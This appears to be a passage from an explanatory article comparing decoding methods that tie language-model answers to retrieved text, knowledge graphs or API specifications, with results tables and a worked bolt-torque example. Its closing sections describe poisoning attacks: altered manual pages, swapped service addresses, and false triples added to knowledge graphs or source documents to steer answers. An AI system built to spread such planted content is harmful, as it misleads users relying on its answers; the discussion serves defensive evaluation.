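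The tests used three open models and four question sets: two medical, one general, and one about aeronautics and space. In most tests, the model received only the passage containing the answer, so search errors did not affect the results. The table shows averages over the four sets.

| Model | Verbatim quotations, free | Verbatim quotations, constrained | Exactly the right quotation, free | Exactly the right quotation, constrained |
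|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.0% | 100.0% | 20.1% | 21.4% |
| Mistral Nemo | 63.9% | 98.5% | 24.1% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 87.1% | 100.0% | 32.8% | 32.6% |

With the constraint, 98.1% to 100% of quotations were verbatim, depending on the model and question set. Without it, the lowest figure was 37.1%, for Mistral Nemo on one of the medical sets.

The few false quotations that remained seem to come from tokenisation. The system switches to constrained decoding when the model writes the token "[", but the vocabulary also has tokens such as "[S", which combine the bracket with the first letter of the next word. If the model picks one of those, the quotation is unconstrained. Signé and colleagues suggest adding special tokens to the vocabulary to mark the start and end of a quotation.

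An ordinary text search after the model has finished would catch these cases, as well as most false quotations from an unconstrained model. Masking can hide such errors, as in the earlier example, because the model writes some other phrase from the page, which will be genuine but may be the wrong one.

That may be why the effect on correctness was mixed. On one medical set, Mistral Nemo's share of exactly right quotations rose from 30.9% to 41.5%. Those passages average only five tokens, so the mask left the model few phrases to choose from. On the aeronautical questions, when the prompt also included four irrelevant passages, the same model's share fell from 29.9% to 26.0%. Its ability to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones hardly changed, and across all three models the constraint lowered accuracy on that task by at most 2.5 percentage points.

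DistilBERT, a small model that only marks where the answer starts and ends in a passage, picked out the exact answer to 66.2% of the aeronautical questions, compared with at most 40.0% for constrained decoding. It had an advantage because it was trained on SQuAD, the source of these questions. On the medical set with short passages, it picked out the exact answer only 2.2% of the time. It also cannot combine two passages or write a sentence around a quotation.

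The constraint also slows down answers. On the medical set with the longest passages, answers took 6.0 to 6.6 seconds with the constraint and 1.6 to 2.5 without it. Signé and colleagues attribute the delay to the number of quotations, but the length of the retrieved text seems to matter as well. When they added the four irrelevant passages to the aeronautical questions, Llama's time per answer rose from 0.8 to 4.2 seconds with the constraint and from 0.6 to 0.8 without it.

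### Outside the brackets

The mechanic needs to know that the torque is 40.5 Nm. That number appears nowhere on the page, so the model cannot put it in brackets and has to calculate it in unconstrained text. As with the reasoning constraint described earlier, it can quote both rules exactly and still answer 35 Nm. A reader who sees two exact quotations from an approved manual may be less inclined to check the arithmetic. Signé and colleagues point out that the guarantee covers only the words in the brackets, and that the model still chooses what to quote and how to link it to the question.

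If the search has also returned the page for the similar bolt, the model can quote that bolt's 30 Nm just as exactly. It can also change a quotation's meaning by cutting it, for example by shortening "do not exceed a torque of 45 Nm" to "exceed a torque of 45 Nm", which is still a continuous stretch of the page. The model may also open no brackets, in which case the whole answer is ordinary generated text.

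### Reasoning along the paths of a graph

A stricter method constrains the reasoning as well as the quotations. It needs a knowledge graph, which stores facts as triples, each consisting of two things and the relation between them. One triple might link a pump to a bolt that it contains, and another might link that bolt to its torque of 45 Nm. Together they form a path from the pump to the torque. In the method of Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, a model can reason only along paths that exist in the graph. It works in four steps:

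1. Software finds the things named in the question and collects every path of up to two triples that starts from one of them.
2. It writes each path out as text, splits the text into tokens and stores them in a trie, a tree in which texts with the same beginning share a branch.
3. A small model trained for this task writes a path, using only tokens that continue a branch of the trie, and then suggests an answer. It produces ten such pairs in parallel.
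4. A general model reads the ten paths and suggested answers and writes the final answer.

For a question q, a path w and a suggested answer a, the probability in step 3 is

P(a, w | q) = P(a | q, w) × ∏ᵢ P(wᵢ | q, w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) C(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

where C is 1 if the tokens so far begin some path in the trie and 0 otherwise. C applies only to the path. The small model's suggestion and the general model's final answer are both unconstrained.

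On WebQSP, a standard set of questions about a large public knowledge graph, the system gave at least one correct answer to 92.6% of questions, compared with 90.7% for the best earlier method. On CWQ, which has harder questions, the system scored 75.8% and the best earlier method scored 69.5%. The system took 3.6 seconds per WebQSP question, compared with 16.1 seconds for a method in which a model explores the graph step by step.

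Luo and colleagues describe the result as reasoning with zero hallucination, meaning that every path exists in the graph. Their comparison shows that a model can still answer correctly without a real path. When they removed the constraint, the share of CWQ questions answered correctly stayed almost the same, but only 48.1% of the correct answers came with a real path. For example, when asked where the American football player JaMarcus Russell was from, the unconstrained model wrote a path that gave his birthplace as Tampa, then correctly answered "Mobile, Alabama".

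A path can exist in the graph and still not answer the question. When Luo and colleagues kept the constraint but replaced the specially trained small model with an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, the share of WebQSP questions with a correct answer fell from 92.7% to 28.3%. So the constraint limits the model to paths in the graph, but the model needs training to choose a useful one.

A relevant path also doesn't always prove the answer. Asked who the historian Niall Ferguson's wife is, the system went from Ferguson to his child and from the child to a parent, Ayaan Hirsi Ali. The answer is correct, but two people can have a child without being married.

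The method also fails when the graph or trie lacks what the question needs. About a fifth of CWQ questions require three or more triples (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *RAG Safety*), so a trie of two-triple paths may not contain the whole chain. On 100 medical questions with a specialised graph, the method added only two correct answers for one general model and four for another. To use it on a maintenance manual, someone would first have to convert the manual into a graph, and any mistake in the conversion would become a permitted path.

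### Retrieval and constraints together

Few studies have measured retrieval and constrained decoding both separately and in combination. Maninger and colleagues did so in July 2026 for code that calls web services. Both methods used each service's published specification. Retrieval added the five most relevant entries to the prompt, and the constraints described earlier limited the model to calls that the specification allows.

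The study tested 24 open models, although one could not run with constraints. The main test had 395 tasks for four services, including Slack and Google Calendar. In one version the model wrote the whole call, and in the other it received the correct operation and filled in the arguments. The table shows the relative change in the average share of correct calls.

| Help given to the model | Whole call | Arguments only |
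|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | +113% | −3% |
| Constraints | +209% | +143% |
| Both | +332% | +111% |

These percentages are large because the models did poorly without constraints, averaging 13% correct for whole calls and 26% for arguments. A 332% increase from 13% gives about 56%. The comparison is also a little uneven because the averages may cover different groups of models. They leave out models that produced no runnable code, and several models failed this way only without constraints.

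Without help, 31% of whole calls used an operation that did not exist, and 39% of the completed calls in the other version had arguments that the specification did not allow. Constraints cut both rates to zero. But by the estimate above, more than four in ten whole calls were still wrong with both kinds of help, even though the specification allowed all of them. The search was probably not the main cause, because the right entry was among the five retrieved for 95.2% of tasks.

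Retrieval sometimes made results worse. Models that had read about optional arguments tended to fill them in unnecessarily, and several models scored lower with both kinds of help than with neither. On 28 other tasks from real software projects, retrieval again reduced invented operations and arguments but barely changed correctness. A mechanic's assistant could fail in the same way if it found the right page but applied a rule from it that does not concern her bolt.

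### Making supported words more likely

Soft methods change the model's probabilities without forbidding anything. Many of them build on context-aware decoding, from 2024, which runs the model twice for each token, once with the retrieved documents and once without. Tokens that become more likely when the documents are present get a further boost. In the form that Shihab and colleagues give, the new probability of a token y is proportional to

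p(y | x, D, answer so far)^(1+β) / p(y | x, answer so far)^β

where x is the question, D the documents and β the strength of the boost. With β = 0 the model behaves as usual.

Suppose the manufacturer has raised the dry torque to 50 Nm, the page gives the new value, and the model learned 45 in training. With the page in the prompt, the model assigns "50" a probability of 0.4 and "45" a probability of 0.6. Without the page, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9. With β = 1, the two tokens get weights of 0.4²/0.1 = 1.6 and 0.6²/0.9 = 0.4, so the probability of "50" rises from 0.4 to 0.8.

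Shihab and colleagues' own method, Grounded Decoding (June 2026), also runs the model twice, but the second run has the documents and no question. Let p_full be the probability with both and p_ret the probability with the documents alone. Both runs include the answer so far. The new probability is proportional to

p_full(y)^(1/(1+ρ)) × p_ret(y)^(ρ/(1+ρ))

This distribution minimises the sum of its Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) from p_full and ρ times its divergence from p_ret. Setting ρ = 0 gives ordinary RAG, and as ρ grows the distribution approaches p_ret. If p_ret is 0.9 for "50" and 0.1 for "45" in the example, then with ρ = 1 the weights are √(0.4 × 0.9) = 0.60 for "50" and √(0.6 × 0.1) = 0.24 for "45", which gives "50" a probability of 71%. Because the formula multiplies the two probabilities, a token with a very low probability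 in either run ends up unlikely.

In the full version, ρ changes from token to token:

ρ = ρ_max × (retrieval score) × (disagreement between the two runs)

The retrieval score is higher when the search rates its results as more relevant. In a sample sentence about a novelist's birth, the documents-only run had an exponent of 0.66 at the year and 0.64 at the birthplace, but at most 0.14 at words such as "was" and "in". The method therefore intervenes mostly where the model states a fact.

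Shihab and colleagues tested the methods with Llama 3 8B under the same conditions:

| Measure | Ordinary RAG | Context-aware decoding | Grounded Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly right answers, Natural Questions | 41.2% | 42.1% | 47.6% |
| Answers supported by the evidence, Natural Questions | 62.1% | 65.4% | 74.8% |
| Citation quality (F1) | 47.5 | 49.8 | 58.6 |
| Correct facts in short biographies | 71.2% | 74.5% | 84.5% |
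| Time per token | 12.5 ms | 24.1 ms | 25.0 ms |

The biographies had 23.4 facts on average instead of 24.5, so the gains do not come from saying much less. Most of the improvement came from the documents-only run. When the researchers replaced it with a run that had only the question, the biography score fell from 84.5% to 76.5%. Running the model twice doubles the time per token, and 15.5% of the biographies' facts were still wrong. The results come from one fairly small model.

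The documents-only run omits the question, so if the prompt contains pages on two bolts, nothing in that run shows which one the mechanic means unless the answer so far has already named it. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work less well when the documents describe several things, or when the answer requires combining passages. A calculated value such as 40.5 is not in the documents, so the method could make the model less likely to produce it. Writing out "45 × 0.9 =" first should help, since both runs would then include the working.

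Nguyen, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *GRAD*, avoid the second run. Their method, published in November 2025, prepares a table of which token followed which in a small set of sample texts, along with the total score that the model gave to each such step. While the model writes, the system looks up its last token in the table, rescales the scores it finds there and adds them to the model's own:

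final score = model's score + α × rescaled table score

Despite its name, Graph-Retrieved Adaptive Decoding uses a table built from 100 training examples per test, not passages retrieved for the question. It also uses only the one preceding token, so after "of" it would favour the same numbers whichever bolt the sentence was about.

The method still helped the small models in the study. On short factual questions, Llama 3.2 3B's share of correct answers rose from 20.5% to 27.4%, while its refusals rose from 2.1% to 7.1%. But the method is sensitive to α. On another set of questions, 68.9% of Qwen2.5 3B's answers were truthful with α = 0.1, 57.5% with α = 1 and 30.0% with α = 2. Context-aware decoding did little in these tests. In one of them, the prompts contained no documents, so it had no context to amplify.

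In *LFD*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025) adjust a model's output using predictions from one of its own internal layers. They found that, in Llama 2 7B, deleting the answer from the documents changed attention most in the middle layers, and that the last layers seemed to rely more on what the model had learned in training. Their method picks a layer from the second half of the model, computes that layer's next-token probabilities, and multiplies them by those of the final layer. It excludes tokens whose probability in the chosen layer is too low.

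### Decoding from a tampered store

All of these methods use the retrieved text as the standard. If someone has changed a torque of 45 Nm to 85 Nm on the page, Constrained Hybrid Decoding reproduces "a torque of 85 Nm" exactly, and the quotation counts as verbatim. The tests with false articles showed that a strong model sometimes overrides a false page from memory, but it could not do so inside the brackets, because the mask would block 45, which is not on the page. To give the correct torque, the model would have to close the bracket and use its own words.

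Constraints built from a specification have the same problem. If an attacker replaces a web service's address in the specification, the mask will permit the attacker's address and block the real one. An unconstrained model that learned the real address in training might still use it. Maninger and colleagues tested only genuine specifications.

In both cases the operator can choose which text the constraint comes from. If the system built its suffix tree from a signed copy of the manual instead of the live store, the model could not quote 85 Nm, since the signed copy does not contain it. The page in the prompt would still give the false torque, and the model could still repeat it outside the brackets.

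Soft methods can make a model more likely to repeat false information from an altered page. If the genuine 50 in the example above were replaced with a false 85 and the probabilities stayed the same, the model would give the false torque 40% of the time without these methods, 80% with context-aware decoding and 71% with Grounded Decoding. The variable weight in Grounded Decoding may increase this risk. It rises when the two runs disagree, as they do when the model, given the question, tends not to follow a false page. It also rises with the relevance of the retrieved text, and attackers write planted texts to score highly on relevance.

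Shihab and colleagues concede that their method may faithfully reproduce incorrect text and that it makes a system more sensitive to poisoned collections. They recommend filtering the retrieved text and verifying its sources. They did not measure the effect, and a search found no experiments that run constrained or context-weighted decoding on planted passages.

The closest test of a soft method uses FaithEval, a benchmark that includes passages that contradict one another. On these passages, Nguyen, Gupta and colleagues' method improved accuracy by at most 2.4 points, and context-aware decoding did not change accuracy. Nguyen, Gupta and colleagues left out the part of FaithEval with passages that contradict known facts, because its scoring procedure was not public. Even a good result on that part would have been ambiguous for security, because it rewards a model for following the passage,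 and a model that repeated a planted torque value would score a point.

There is one direct experiment on graphs. Zhao and colleagues attacked four systems, including graph-constrained reasoning, by adding false triples to the knowledge graph. For each question, GPT-4 suggested five plausible wrong answers, and the attack added up to four triples per answer to create false paths from the question's subject to those answers. The part of the graph that the systems searched for each question had about 4,200 triples on average, and the attack added at most 20. The false triples used only entities and relations already in the graph, which makes them harder to spot.

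In one example, the question was about the language of the country that appointed the Chilean politician Michelle Bachelet to office. A false triple gave her nationality as German, which created a path to the German language. Graph-constrained reasoning collects its paths from the altered graph, so the trie includes paths like this along with genuine ones. A model that follows such a path is still reasoning faithfully by Luo and colleagues' definition.

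The table shows results on WebQSP. F1 combines the share of a system's answers that are correct with the share of correct answers it finds.

| System | F1 before the attack | F1 after the attack | First answer was one of the attacker's |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 70.3 | 38.1 | 42.8% |
| SubgraphRAG | 66.9 | 50.2 | 18.9% |
| G-retriever | 52.4 | 46.3 | 15.0% |
| Graph-constrained reasoning | 71.1 | 63.9 | 14.4% |

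Graph-constrained reasoning lost 10% of its F1 score, the smallest relative loss of the four. The constraint does not explain this, because it permits every false path. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the general model in the last step, GPT-3.5 Turbo, rejected some of the false answers. This can only be part of the explanation, because RoG lost 36% of its score even when GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote its final answers.

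The design of the attack probably played a part too. Zhao and colleagues chose where to put the false triples using the same language model that RoG uses to plan its searches, so the false paths were the kind that RoG looks for. An attack designed around the small model in graph-constrained reasoning might do more damage to that system. Zhao and colleagues also did not test graph-constrained reasoning with the constraint switched off, which would have shown what effect the constraint has under attack.

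An attacker can sometimes corrupt the graph without having access to it. Many systems use a language model to build the graph from ordinary documents, and Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, attacked those documents. One of their attacks changed influential words, using cues such as pronouns, so that the model linked facts incorrectly. Changing less than 0.05% of the text reduced the accuracy of the system's answers from 95% to 50%, and the defences they tried did not detect it. The systems they tested did not use constrained decoding, but a trie built from such a graph would contain the false links and lack some of the true ones. The model could then be unable to write the correct path even if it had learned the fact in training.
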